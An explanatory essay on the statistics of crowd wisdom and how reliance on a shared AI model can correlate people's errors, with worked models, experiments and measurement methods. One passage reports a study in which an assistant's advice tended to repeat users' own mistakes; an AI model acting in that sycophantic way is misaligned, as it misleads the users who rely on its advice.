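# Do people who use the same AI model still reach independent conclusions?

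## Why a crowd's accuracy depends on independent errors

The wisdom of crowds is a statistical effect in which the average or majority of many people's separate answers to a question is often closer to the truth than most of the individual answers. The effect depends on people's errors being at least partly independent of one another. AI models are relevant to this condition because very large numbers of people now ask the same few systems their questions.

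Suppose a thousand people each ask the same chatbot whether a new drug will pass its final trial. Each person reads the answer carefully, weighs it against what they already know, and makes up their own mind. Seven hundred conclude that the drug will pass, and somebody cites their agreement as strong evidence. That majority could contain several hundred separate judgments or close to one, even if everyone was careful.

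### The ox at Plymouth

The standard example of a wise crowd comes from a 1906 livestock show in Plymouth, England. Visitors paid sixpence to write down a guess of an ox's weight after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards and discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, leaving 787. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported that the middle guess was within 1 per cent of the true weight, which he thought spoke better for democratic judgment than might have been expected. Wallis (2014) went back to the worksheets for *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* and found that Galton's printed figures were slightly off. The median guess was 1,208 lb, while the mean guess was 1,197 lb, the same as the ox's weight.

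The individual visitors were far less accurate. Their guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, and half fell outside the range from 1,162 to 1,236 lb.

Each guess is the true weight plus an error, which may be positive or negative, so the mean guess is the true weight plus the mean error. If one visitor guessing 50 lb too high doesn't make the next any more likely to guess too high, the positive and negative errors mostly cancel. The typical error of the mean is then the typical error of a single guess divided by the square root of the number of guesses. For 787 guesses with a typical error of 62 lb, that is 62 divided by 28, or a little over 2 lb. An exactly correct mean was therefore somewhat lucky, but independent errors centred on the truth should produce a miss of about two or three pounds.

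If all the competitors used a rule of thumb that runs 40 lb high, the mean would also be about 40 lb too high. A million more guesses would not correct it, because averaging removes only the part of the error that people do not share. Galton came close to this point when he tried to explain why the guesses did not follow the bell curve he had fitted to them. One explanation he offered was that the competitors had been using a small number of different methods.

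The ox example covers only one question. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, put 1,000 questions on 50 topics to nearly 2,000 people online. On a single question, the crowd's answer ranked at about the 65th percentile of individual answers, which is better than average but not remarkable. Over a whole topic of 20 questions, the crowd rose to about the 85th percentile, because people who did well on one question tended to do worse on others, while the crowd was more consistent.

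### Condorcet's theorem and the meaning of independence

The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, shows that votes behave much like guesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group that decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half (competence), and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is (independence). Under those two conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows through odd sizes, which avoid ties.

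If three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability 0.648, which is the chance that all three are right (0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (0.432). With 101 voters the probability rises to about 0.98, and with 1,001 the chance of a wrong majority drops below one in ten billion. Nobody should believe that a real electorate is this reliable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the promise of near-infallibility as a reason to doubt the theorem's premises.

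Independence is usually the doubtful premise, and it needs careful wording because competent people often agree. Two good jurors who never speak to each other will tend to reach the same verdict, since both are responding to what the defendant did. If the first votes guilty, the second is more likely to vote guilty too. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, observe that this correlation is what one would hope for. The classical theorem requires a narrower kind of independence, which is independence given the truth. Someone who already knows that the defendant is innocent should not think the second juror any more or less likely to be wrong after learning that the first was wrong.

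Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate a failure of this condition with the weather. Suppose sunshine makes jurors lenient. Then, even with the facts of the case fixed, one vote of "innocent" suggests that the sun is out and that other jurors will vote the same way, even if the jurors have never met. A secret ballot stops votes from influencing each other, but it doesn't remove common causes such as the same witness reports, the same concepts and methods, or the same hot room. A chatbot that all the jurors had consulted would be another common cause, and a strong one, because it would bear directly on the verdict. In the extreme case where most people simply follow one opinion leader, the majority is no more likely to be right than the leader, so the seven hundred votes in the drug case would amount to one judgment.

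If we take as given everything the voters share, including the chatbot's answer, their remaining errors may be independent. But on questions where the shared evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding voters makes a wrong majority verdict more likely.

### Spread is something else

It is tempting to judge a crowd's independence by the variety of its answers. Variety, or spread, does have an exact relation to accuracy, which the social scientist Scott Page named the diversity prediction theorem:

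squared error of the crowd's mean = average squared error of its members − spread

Spread here is the variance of the answers around their own mean, regardless of the true value. At Plymouth the crowd's squared error was zero, so the visitors' average squared error equalled their spread, 62 squared. The equation holds for any set of answers, independent or not. Adding spread does not by itself make a crowd more accurate, since a batch of wild guessers would raise the members' average error along with the spread.

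A group's answers can be independent, widely spread or accurate in almost any combination. If a thousand surveyors measure one field with good instruments, their answers barely differ, but their small errors are independent and their average is right. If a thousand people copy a figure from the same almanac, their answers also agree, but they will all be wrong if the figure is a misprint. If each of them adds a hunch to the misprinted figure, their answers may vary widely but still be centred on the misprint. Independence alone doesn't make a crowd accurate either. If 101 independent voters are each right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

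When people's answers grow more alike after they start using the same AI model, they may have learned the same truth or picked up the same error. Researchers cannot tell which from the answers alone if they have only a single question and nobody yet knows its correct answer.

### What happens when people see one another's answers

Experimenters studied this problem well before chatbots, with other people as the source of influence. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment with 144 students in Zurich, split into 12 groups of 12. Sitting in separate cubicles, the students answered six factual questions five times each, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006 (198). They were paid only for accuracy, so nobody had a reason to conform for its own sake. On two questions they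 saw none of the others' answers, on two they saw the group's mean after each round, and on the remaining two they saw all twelve answers.

When the students saw other people's answers, the spread of their estimates fell sharply, but the error of the group's average fell only slightly. The estimates also shifted so that the right answer lay nearer the edge of the group's range than the middle, which made the range less useful to an outsider trying to find that answer. The students' confidence rose more than it did without feedback.

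Many students missed by orders of magnitude, so the ordinary mean was a poor summary of their estimates. For the murders question it was 838, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues scored the groups by the geometric mean but showed the students the ordinary mean. The small improvement they saw came partly from that choice, because the geometric means started out too low and showing students the inflated ordinary mean pulled them up.

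The Zurich result is milder than the word "undermine" in the study's title suggests. By Page's equation, if the spread of estimates falls and the crowd's error barely moves, the members' average error must have fallen. Becker's 2018 dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, makes this argument and cites Farrell's reanalysis of the Zurich data, which found that individual error had gone down. The students did become more confident, though, and their closer agreement would mislead anyone who took it as a sign of reliability. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls the lack of a group benefit surprising, because earlier work had found that statistical feedback made estimates more accurate.

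A larger experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, did find a benefit, and linked it to who could see whose answers. It placed people in online networks of 40 and had them estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Participants answered once alone, then revised twice after seeing their neighbours' average answer. In the decentralized networks, each person had four neighbours. In the centralized ones, one randomly chosen person was at the centre, and the other 39 saw only that person's answer. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's answers. The experiment had 1,360 participants in total, according to the dissertation.

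In the decentralized networks, the spread of answers fell by 43 per cent. Individual error fell by 23 per cent, and the error of the group's mean fell by about 10 per cent. The control group's mean did not improve. Becker and colleagues trace the gain to weight on advice, the fraction of the way that a person moves from their first answer to the advice they see. People who started close to the truth moved less than people who started far from it, even after allowing for how far each person was from their neighbours' average. This shifted the group's mean towards the more accurate members.

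In the centralized networks, the spread of answers shrank just as much, by 42 per cent, but the group's mean did not reliably become more accurate. Groups moved towards the first answer of the person in the middle, and the gap between that answer and the group's correlated at 0.92 with the group's subsequent movement. The error of the mean fell by 43 per cent when this influence was towards the truth and rose by 19 per cent when it was away from it.

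Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the size found in the decentralized networks, which is plausible. But that improvement was a modest 10 per cent, and it depends on accurate people being less willing to revise their estimates. Becker notes that for yes-or-no beliefs, confidence seems to go with accuracy only where the majority is already right. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and concluded that the effect of a network's shape depends on how the first estimates are distributed. The crowd's accuracy also depends on what people see. When Simoiu and colleagues showed participants the crowd's running answer before they gave their own, the crowd did worse than with no social information. Showing the three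 latest or three most confident answers made little difference.

### One adviser, consulted in private

An AI model with many users is a shared adviser, so the arrangement looks much more like the centralized network than the decentralized one. During a consultation, users get answers from the model and not from each other. This removes the mechanism behind the gain in the decentralized networks, where good answers could spread from the people who had them to the people who did not. For example, a pharmacist who spots the chatbot's mistake about a drug corrects only their own answer.

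The comparison with the person in the middle is imperfect, and the differences make a shared AI model less worrying in some ways and more worrying in others. Becker and colleagues picked that person at random, so there was no reason to expect better answers from them than from anyone else. A good AI model often gives better answers than the person asking would, and following it is then sensible. It can also give reasons, which the user can check, whereas the experiments passed along only numbers. But each person in the middle influenced one group on a handful of questions, while people consult a popular model on everything from tax to medicine, and a mistake it tends to make can recur whenever someone asks the same question.

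When people consult a chatbot privately, its influence on their answers is hard to see. In the Zurich experiment, both the students and the experimenters knew that the students had looked at each other's answers. But when a thousand people each ask the same chatbot at home, they appear to have reached their answers independently, and whoever counts their votes has no record of the common source.

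The groups in Zurich had 12 members and the online networks had 40, while a popular AI model has many millions of users. Those users are not a single crowd answering one question. They word their questions differently, the same model can give different answers to the same words, and many people use a competitor's product. These differences reduce the shared part of their errors, but the size of that reduction has to be measured.

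Averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares. If every visitor at Plymouth had moved halfway from their own guess to the same chatbot's estimate, and that estimate had been 40 lb too high, the crowd's mean would have been about 20 lb too high. The visitors' individual errors would still have cancelled out, but adding more visitors would not have reduced the shared error.

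## How convergence across users is measured

Spread is the easiest measure of convergence to calculate, because it needs only the answers. If three people answer 8, 10 and 15, the mean is 11, the answers lie 3, 1 and 4 away from it, and the spread is the average of the squared distances: (9 + 1 + 16) / 3 = 8.67. If the same people consulted a chatbot and then answered 10, 11 and 13.5, the spread would drop to 2.17. This drop would show that their answers had converged, but not whether they had become more accurate.

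### Page's identity

If the true value is 10, the squared errors of the first three answers are 4, 0 and 25, which average 9.67. By Page's identity, the squared error of the mean is this average minus the spread, or 9.67 − 8.67 = 1, so the mean is off by one.

Now suppose the chatbot's answer was 12, and each person moved halfway towards it.

| | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
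| Answers | 8, 10, 15 | 10, 11, 13.5 |
| Average squared individual error | 9.67 | 4.42 |
| Spread | 8.67 | 2.17 |
| Squared error of the mean | 1.00 | 2.25 |

The chatbot was a better judge than the typical user, and the average individual error fell by more than half. The mean still moved away from the truth. Since the identity holds both before and after the advice, it also holds for the changes, as Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, point out:

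change in the crowd's squared error = change in average individual squared error − change in spread

So the crowd becomes less accurate exactly when spread falls by more than average individual error does. In the example, spread fell by 6.5 and average individual error by 5.25, so the crowd's squared error rose by the difference, 1.25.

Pilgrim and Becker derived the rule for people who influence one another, but it is arithmetic, so it applies whatever caused the answers to change. They also reanalysed six published experiments and found that spread fell in 90 per cent of 2,236 group trials. Spread therefore usually falls when people take any notice of each other, so a fall is not a warning sign by itself.

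The identity is only algebra, and people have read too much into it. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that it guarantees only that the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average squared error of its members. It holds exactly for means and squared errors, but not for medians or votes. With a single question, a mean that is off by 1.5 may also be due to chance.

### Error correlation and the effective number of judges

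To separate bad luck from shared error, researchers need the same people to answer many questions. They can then calculate the correlation r between any two people's signed errors. r is close to 1 if both people overshoot on the same questions and undershoot on the same questions, and close to 0 if one person's errors don't predict the other's.

A correlation is hard to interpret without knowing what it costs the crowd. Suppose n people have errors of the same variance, and every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of their mean error is then the variance of one person's error multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. For m independent judges the multiplier would be 1/m. Setting the two equal gives

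effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.2, 100 people are equivalent to 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8, independent judges. A thousand people are equivalent to 4.98, and no crowd can reach 5, because the number approaches a limit of 1/r as the crowd grows, where r is the correlation. Even a very small correlation therefore matters in a large crowd. A correlation of 0.01 would be nearly impossible to notice between two particular users, and a committee of ten would still be equivalent to 9.2 independent judges, but a crowd of ten million would be equivalent to only about 100.

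The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applies it to panels of AI models that grade text. The formula assumes equal correlations, and Kohli tests this with a second estimate that doesn't need the assumption. The assumption is likely to fail for users of AI, because people who consult one company's chatbot may share errors with each other but not with a competitor's customers. A single average r would hide that difference.

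Correlation also misses a bias that is the same on every question. If everyone guesses 40 lb too high for every ox, calculating r removes the 40 lb, because it subtracts each person's average error. The remaining errors may be uncorrelated, and the formula would then count every judge as independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) avoids this by splitting each error into an overall bias, a part shared by all answers to the same question, and a remainder, which is the only part that shrinks when more answers are averaged.

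### The shared-error index and the dependence penalty

Many judgments are either right or wrong, such as whether a spot on a scan is cancer. He, Li and colleagues (2025) defined a shared-error index in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, for an experiment in which medical students diagnosed lung cancer. For each scan a student got wrong, they count how many others in the same experimental group also got it wrong, then average these counts to get the student's score. A student who misjudged two scans, one along with five others and one along with six, scores 5.5. The group's index is the average of its students' scores, excluding students who made no errors.

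The index is easy to understand, but it falls as accuracy rises, even if people's errors become no more independent. Suppose 84 people make fully independent errors. If each is right 70 per cent of the time, then when one person misreads a scan, on average 30 per cent of the other 83 will misread it too, which gives an index of about 25. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, the index is about 17. He and colleagues found lower values in the groups that had AI help, and some of that drop is due to higher accuracy alone.

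Their other measure, the dependence penalty, compares a group's accuracy with what it would be if its members' errors were independent. For three judges who are wrong with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, the majority of an independent group is right with probability

1 − (q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃ − 2q₁q₂q₃)

Three independent judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time give a correct majority 89.6 per cent of the time. If they always make their mistakes together, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, and the penalty is 9.6 percentage points. He and colleagues estimated the penalty by simulation. They drew trios of students at random from the same experimental group, took each trio's majority verdict on a randomly chosen scan, and subtracted the average accuracy of these verdicts from the average accuracy the formula predicts for independent judges.

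The penalty adjusts for accuracy, but only partly. Three judges who always err together lose 9.6 points at 80 per cent accuracy and only 4.3 points at 95 per cent, because a majority vote has fewer errors to correct. At 50 per cent they lose nothing, because the majority is right half the time whether the judges err independently or together. Kohli, who calls a similar quantity the Condorcet gap, found that it shrank as accuracy rose. The penalty could therefore be smaller in a more accurate group even if its errors are just as correlated as those of a less accurate one.

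### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement rises with accuracy, even when people's errors are independent. Two independent people who are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their records of right and wrong answers will match on 82 per cent. At 50 per cent accuracy, their records would match on only half. If AI makes people more accurate, the rise in matching records will therefore look like convergence even if there is none.

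Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this when they compared the mistakes of image-recognition systems with those of people. Their measure, error consistency, adapts Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters. If the two accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then

expected match = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

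Suppose two people's records match on 91 per cent of questions. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. If each is right half the time, the same match rate gives an error consistency of 0.82. Independent errors would give a value of 0, and a negative value means the two people's errors coincide less often than expected by chance.

Error consistency considers only whether each person was right, so two people who choose different wrong options on a multiple-choice question count as agreeing, even though a shared adviser would more likely have led them to the same wrong option. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which counts only identical choices as agreement. It can also use the probabilities an AI model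 gives each option. When people pick a single option, the observed agreement is the share of questions on which they pick the same one. The agreement expected by chance is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/w, where a₁ and a₂ are the shares of questions each person gets right and w is the number of wrong options per question. Two people who are each right 70 per cent of the time on four-option questions would be expected to pick the same option on 52 per cent of them by chance. If they do so on 76 per cent, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

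This chance term assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, but human mistakes seldom follow that pattern. If most people who don't know the capital of Australia choose Sydney, CAPA will be above zero for two strangers even if neither has ever used a chatbot.

### Hard questions make strangers err together

Two students who have never met will both tend to miss the hardest question on an exam. Software engineers ran into this problem when they had separate teams write the same program to improve reliability. Eckhardt and Lee showed that independently written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are difficult for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989) built on this work in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*.

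Differences in question difficulty can make people's errors correlate even when they don't use AI or communicate. Suppose half the questions are easy, with each person wrong 5 per cent of the time, and half are hard, with each person wrong 35 per cent of the time. Each person is then wrong 20 per cent of the time overall. If errors were independent across all questions, two people would both be wrong on 4 per cent of them. The actual figure is the average of 0.05² and 0.35², or 6.25 per cent. That corresponds to an error correlation of 0.14, which limits a crowd of any size to the equivalent of about seven independent judges. The majority of three such people is correct 85.6 per cent of the time instead of 89.6, a dependence penalty of 4 percentage points.

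Real data show the same thing. Kohli took questions that 100 human annotators had each labelled and drew ten of each question's labels at random. The ten labels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 effective judges, depending on the dataset. These figures are better read as the effect of the questions alone, because random drawing erases any influence that particular annotators had on each other. Kohli instead reads them as a human benchmark that AI panels fall short of. In the lung-cancer experiment, the groups that never saw AI had penalties of 5 to 6 points.

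A penalty or correlation measured among AI users therefore means little until researchers compare it with the same measure in people who answered the same questions without AI. Adjusting statistically for question difficulty is a poor substitute, because it can remove the convergence researchers are trying to measure. If a chatbot gives everyone the same wrong answer to a question, that question becomes hard for its users, and after adjusting for that difficulty, researchers will find the users' remaining errors independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič sampled AI models repeatedly and found that one model's answers to any given question varied independently around that model's average. Across questions, however, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9.

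As a compromise, Kohli sorts questions into three bands by how much the human annotators disagreed, then shuffles each judge's record of right and wrong answers within each band thousands of times. Differences between the bands cannot explain a correlation well above what the shuffled records produce. In a study of AI users, researchers could define the bands by the error rates of the group without AI, which the chatbot cannot have affected.

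### Questions without an answer key

None of these error measures works for questions of values or for forecasts whose outcomes are not yet known. One remaining sign of dependence is a vote with too little dissent. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often independent judges should disagree. If 20 independent judges are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost always right, but at least two judges dissent from it on about 61 per cent of questions. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortfall from this baseline a "dissent deficit". A deficit points to dependence only after one has allowed for easy questions and unequal skill, and calculating it requires some idea of how accurate the judges are.

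The simplest way to measure convergence in opinions is to sort answers into stances and compare the shares. Suppose four policies attract 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of people without AI, and 70, 20, 5 and 5 per cent with it. Entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the stances, where p is a stance's share, summarises each distribution in one number. Here it falls from 1.28 to 0.87. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of stances, which falls from 3.6 to 2.4. (This is a different measure from the effective number of judges.) Ecologists use the same quantity, called Hill-Shannon diversity, to count species.

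Entropy depends only on the share of people who hold each stance, not on what the stances are. If 70 per cent of people favour a law and 30 per cent oppose it, and AI use reverses the two figures, entropy does not change. Similarly, a group split between "strongly agree" and "agree" has the same entropy as one split in the same proportions between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree". Studies should therefore report the full distribution and the stance the AI favoured alongside entropy.

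Essays and explanations contain many claims. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of claims in AI-written text with a procedure that would also suit text written by people. An AI model breaks each text into separate claims. A second model then groups claims that imply each other, so that two wordings of one claim count once. The Hill-Shannon formula gives the effective number of distinct claims. Wright and colleagues prefer this measure to plain entropy because twice as many equally common claims give twice the score.

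Comparing samples of the same size can make the gap between two groups look too small. A thousand claims may include every distinct claim a uniform group makes but miss many rare claims in a varied one. Wright and colleagues therefore use the numbers of claims that appear only once or twice to estimate how much of each group's range of claims the sample covers, then cut the samples down to equal coverage. By their own check, the grouping step missed about 14 per cent of the ungrouped claims that belonged in a group.

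Measuring text-embedding similarity takes less computation. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar matters get similar lists, and researchers average the similarity over all pairs of texts. But "the city should close the centre to cars" and "the city should not close the centre to cars" may well get similar embeddings, because they share a subject and almost every word. If two people ask a chatbot to polish opposing essays, their texts could become more alike while their conclusions stay just as far apart. People can also restate one borrowed conclusion in their own words, which makes their texts look less alike than their conclusions are. Wright and colleagues use embeddings only to shortlist claims that might match, then decide by testing whether each claim implies the other.

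### A study that could detect the effect

Three users each answer five questions and get four right. If they all miss the same question, the majority is right on four of the five. If each misses a different question, the majority is right on all five. Individual scores are the same in both cases. Better data on each user, such as how carefully they read the advice or how confident they felt, would not distinguish the cases either, because they differ only in which questions the users missed together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly argues that research on AI forecasting has concentrated on accuracy, while the risk from widespread reliance on similar systems depends on error correlation.

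To detect whether using the same AI model makes people's conclusions converge, researchers need to give a group of people the same questions and randomly assign who has access to the AI. If people chose for themselves, those who used the AI might already have thought alike, for example because they were younger or in the same line of work. Random assignment also creates a comparison group without AI, which researchers can use to measure how often people make the same errors because of the questions alone.

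Every participant should record an answer before seeing any advice. These first answers show any bias people already share, and comparing them with the final answers shows how much weight each person gave the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from panels of AIs, compared people's accuracy before and after the advice in this way. The group without AI should also answer twice, since some people improve just by thinking again. However, writing down a first answer may make people cling to it, and ordinary users rarely write one down before opening a chatbot. Adding a group that sees the AI's answer straight away would show how much recording a first answer affects the results.

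Researchers also need a record of the advice each person received, since the same model can advise people differently. In the ranking exercise of *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people whose first rankings were better got better advice from the assistant, which tended to repeat users' own mistakes. Advice that repeats a user's mistakes harms that user but may leave errors across the group as varied as before. Without the record, an analyst who saw that variety could wrongly conclude that the assistant's errors had no influence.

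The questions must include some that the AI gets wrong. When the AI is right, people who follow it converge on the truth, so a study with only such questions could find that answers became less varied and more accurate without ever detecting a shared mistake. But including too many questions that the AI gets wrong will exaggerate the harm. Researchers should therefore report the results for right and wrong advice separately, and weight them in any overall figure by how often each occurs in ordinary use.

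The statistical analysis has to treat the questions as a sample, just like the people. He and colleagues used 30 scans, and the AI was right on 83 per cent of them, so a shared AI error could arise on only five. Recruiting ten thousand more students would measure more precisely how people respond to those five scans, but would reveal almost nothing about how they would respond to another scan the AI gets wrong. Rerunning a simulation has the same limit. He and colleagues repeated theirs 5,000 times per group and ran significance tests on the results, but they chose the number of runs themselves, and the tests cannot show that a difference would recur with other patients. Fortuna and Bertalanič, whose models answered each question about 350 times, treat the question as the unit of inference for this reason.

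Studies that collect several answers from each person can overstate their precision if they count every answer as a separate observation. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) warns of this problem in studies of forensic examiners. A practical remedy is to resample both people and questions at random many times, recalculating the measure each time to see how much it varies. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) resamples questions in this way for the chance-corrected measure and shows how to calculate in advance how many questions a study will need.

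## How every user can improve while the crowd gets worse

In the worked example of Page's identity, a chatbot's advice made each of three people more accurate but made their mean less accurate. That could have been bad luck on one question. A small model shows that the same thing can happen on average over many questions, even when the AI is a better judge than any of the people who ask it.

### Averages with a shared adviser

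Suppose 100 people estimate the size of next year's wheat harvest. Each works out an estimate, asks the same AI model, and moves part of the way towards its answer:

final answer = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's answer

Here w is the weight on advice. Subtracting the truth from both sides shows that the errors mix in the same proportions:

final error = (1 − w) × own error + w × AI's error

Suppose people's own errors average zero with a variance of 100, so a typical error is 10 units. The AI's error also averages zero over many questions, but its variance is only 25, so its typical error is 5. People's errors are independent of one another and of the AI's. The AI gives everyone the same answer, and everyone moves halfway towards it, so w is 0.5.

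Independent errors each contribute their variance multiplied by the square of their weight. One person's expected squared error is therefore

0.5² × 100 + 0.5² × 25 = 25 + 6.25 = 31.25

compared with 100 before. Averaging over the crowd divides the first term by 100, because people's own errors mostly cancel. It leaves the second term alone, because every answer contains the same AI error:

25 / 100 + 6.25 = 6.5

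Without the AI, the crowd's expected squared error was 100 / 100 = 1. With the AI, each person's expected squared error is more than two-thirds lower, but the crowd's is 6.5 times as high.

| People in the crowd | Crowd's squared error without AI | Crowd's squared error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 31.25 |
| 5 | 20 | 11.25 |
| 12 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 6.25 |

The AI reduces a group's error if the group has fewer than 12 people and increases it if the group has more. The AI's error accounts for 6.25 of each person's squared error of 31.25, and because everyone shares it, the crowd's squared error never falls below 6.25, however large the crowd. The shared error also means that any two users' errors have a correlation of 0.2. By Kish's formula, 100 people with that correlation are only as accurate as 4.8 independent judges, which again gives a squared error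 of 6.5 (31.25 / 4.8).

Nobody in this crowd gives the AI more weight than is best for their own accuracy. A weight of 0.8 minimises one person's squared error, bringing it down to 20. But if everyone chose 0.8, the crowd's squared error would be about 16. The AI is as accurate as the average of four people, so a crowd of 100 would do best to treat it as four extra members out of 104, a weight of about 0.04. The crowd's squared error would then be 0.96, slightly better than without the AI, but each person's would still be above 92. The best weight for an individual is about twenty times the best weight for the crowd. A plain average doesn't correct for this excess weight, though an analyst who knew the AI's answer and each person's weight could.

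In the model, the AI gives everybody the same answer. If its answers vary from user to user, the part of its error that varies will average out, but this may reduce the crowd's error only slightly. With the error correlation of about 0.9 that Fortuna and Bertalanič found, the crowd's squared error would be 5.9 instead of 6.5.

### A crowd that was already biased

So far, people's errors were independent before they asked the AI, which makes the crowd without the AI look too accurate. Suppose instead that on each question everyone's own estimate is also off by the same amount b, on top of their independent errors, and that this shared bias is unrelated to the AI's error. The crowd's squared error is then 1 + b² without the AI. With the AI it is 0.25 + 0.25b² + 6.25, because moving halfway to the AI's answer halves the bias.

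If b² is 9, the crowd's squared error falls from 10 to 8.75, so the same AI with the same weight now improves the crowd. The two effects balance when

1 + b² = 6.5 + b² / 4

which gives b² = 7.3, a shared bias of about 2.7 units. That is small compared with a typical individual miss of 10, and it would be hard to notice in any one person.

More generally, if the AI's error is unrelated to the crowd's, consulting it improves the crowd's average when

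crowd's squared error without AI > w / (2 − w) × AI's squared error

When people give the AI's answer half the weight (w = 0.5), it improves the crowd's estimate if the crowd's original squared error was more than a third of the AI's. If they adopt the AI's answer outright, the crowd improves only if it was originally less accurate than the AI.

The condition that the errors are unrelated matters, because an AI trained on human writing could have picked up the same bias. Suppose the AI's error is b plus an independent part with a variance of 16, which keeps its total squared error at 25. The crowd's squared error then rises from 10 to 13.25.

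| | Individual squared error | Spread | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared human bias | 100 → 31.25 | 99 → 24.75 | 1 → 6.5 |
| Shared bias, AI's error unrelated | 109 → 33.5 | 99 → 24.75 | 10 → 8.75 |
| Shared bias, AI has it too | 109 → 38 | 99 → 24.75 | 10 → 13.25 |

Spread falls to a quarter of its original value in every row. If everyone moves halfway to the same point, the distances between them halve, wherever that point lies. Individual accuracy also improves in all three crowds, so a researcher who measured only spread and individual accuracy could not tell the crowd that the AI helped from the two it harmed.

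### The same result in votes

If 101 voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each voter instead has a 70 per cent chance of copying the same AI, which is right 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise votes as before, each voter is right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81.

When the AI is right, each voter is right with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, and the majority is almost certainly right. When the AI is wrong, only voters who did not copy it can be right, so each voter is right with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the majority is almost certainly wrong. The majority is therefore right about 90 per cent of the time. Individual accuracy rises from 60 to 81 per cent, but wrong verdicts become about five times as common.

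When the AI is wrong, about 83 of the 101 voters back the wrong answer. An observer who assumed the voters were independent, each right 81 per cent of the time, would treat a majority that large as close to proof that the answer was correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) with the classical version of this model, in which voters copy an "opinion leader" with some probability. If the AI is wrong and voters copy it with probability c, each is right with probability (1 − c) × 0.6, which is above one half only if c is below one-sixth. A large enough crowd will then outvote the AI's mistakes, but if voters copy more often than that, adding voters makes the majority more likely to repeat them.

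### Common causes and opinion leaders

Political theorists studied correlated votes long before chatbots. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), credit Krishna Ladha's papers of 1992 to 1995 with showing that shared information typically makes votes correlate even if jurors don't influence each other. Ladha also proved jury theorems that require much less than full independence. His 1992 paper describes dependence using the correlations between pairs of voters.

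Pairwise correlations are enough to calculate the expected squared error of a crowd's average, but not how often its majority is right. In the copying example, the correlation between two voters' records of right and wrong answers is about 0.29. A crowd without AI would have the same correlation, and the same individual accuracy of 81 per cent, if its members were always right on 55 per cent of questions and independently right with probability 0.578 on the rest. Yet a majority of 101 such members would be right about 97 per cent of the time, and that figure would approach 100 per cent as the crowd grew. The difference is that members of this crowd are never more likely to be wrong than right on any question.

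Dietrich and Spiekermann build their theorem on this kind of difference. They treat everything that influences more than one voter as part of the problem the voters face. A problem is easy if each voter is more likely to get it right than wrong, and difficult if the reverse is true. As the group grows, its majority gets nearly all the easy problems right and nearly all the difficult ones wrong, so its accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy. The AI's answer counts as part of the problem. At a copying rate of 0.7, every question the AI gets right becomes easy and every question it gets wrong becomes difficult, so the majority's accuracy approaches the AI's 90 per cent as the group grows.

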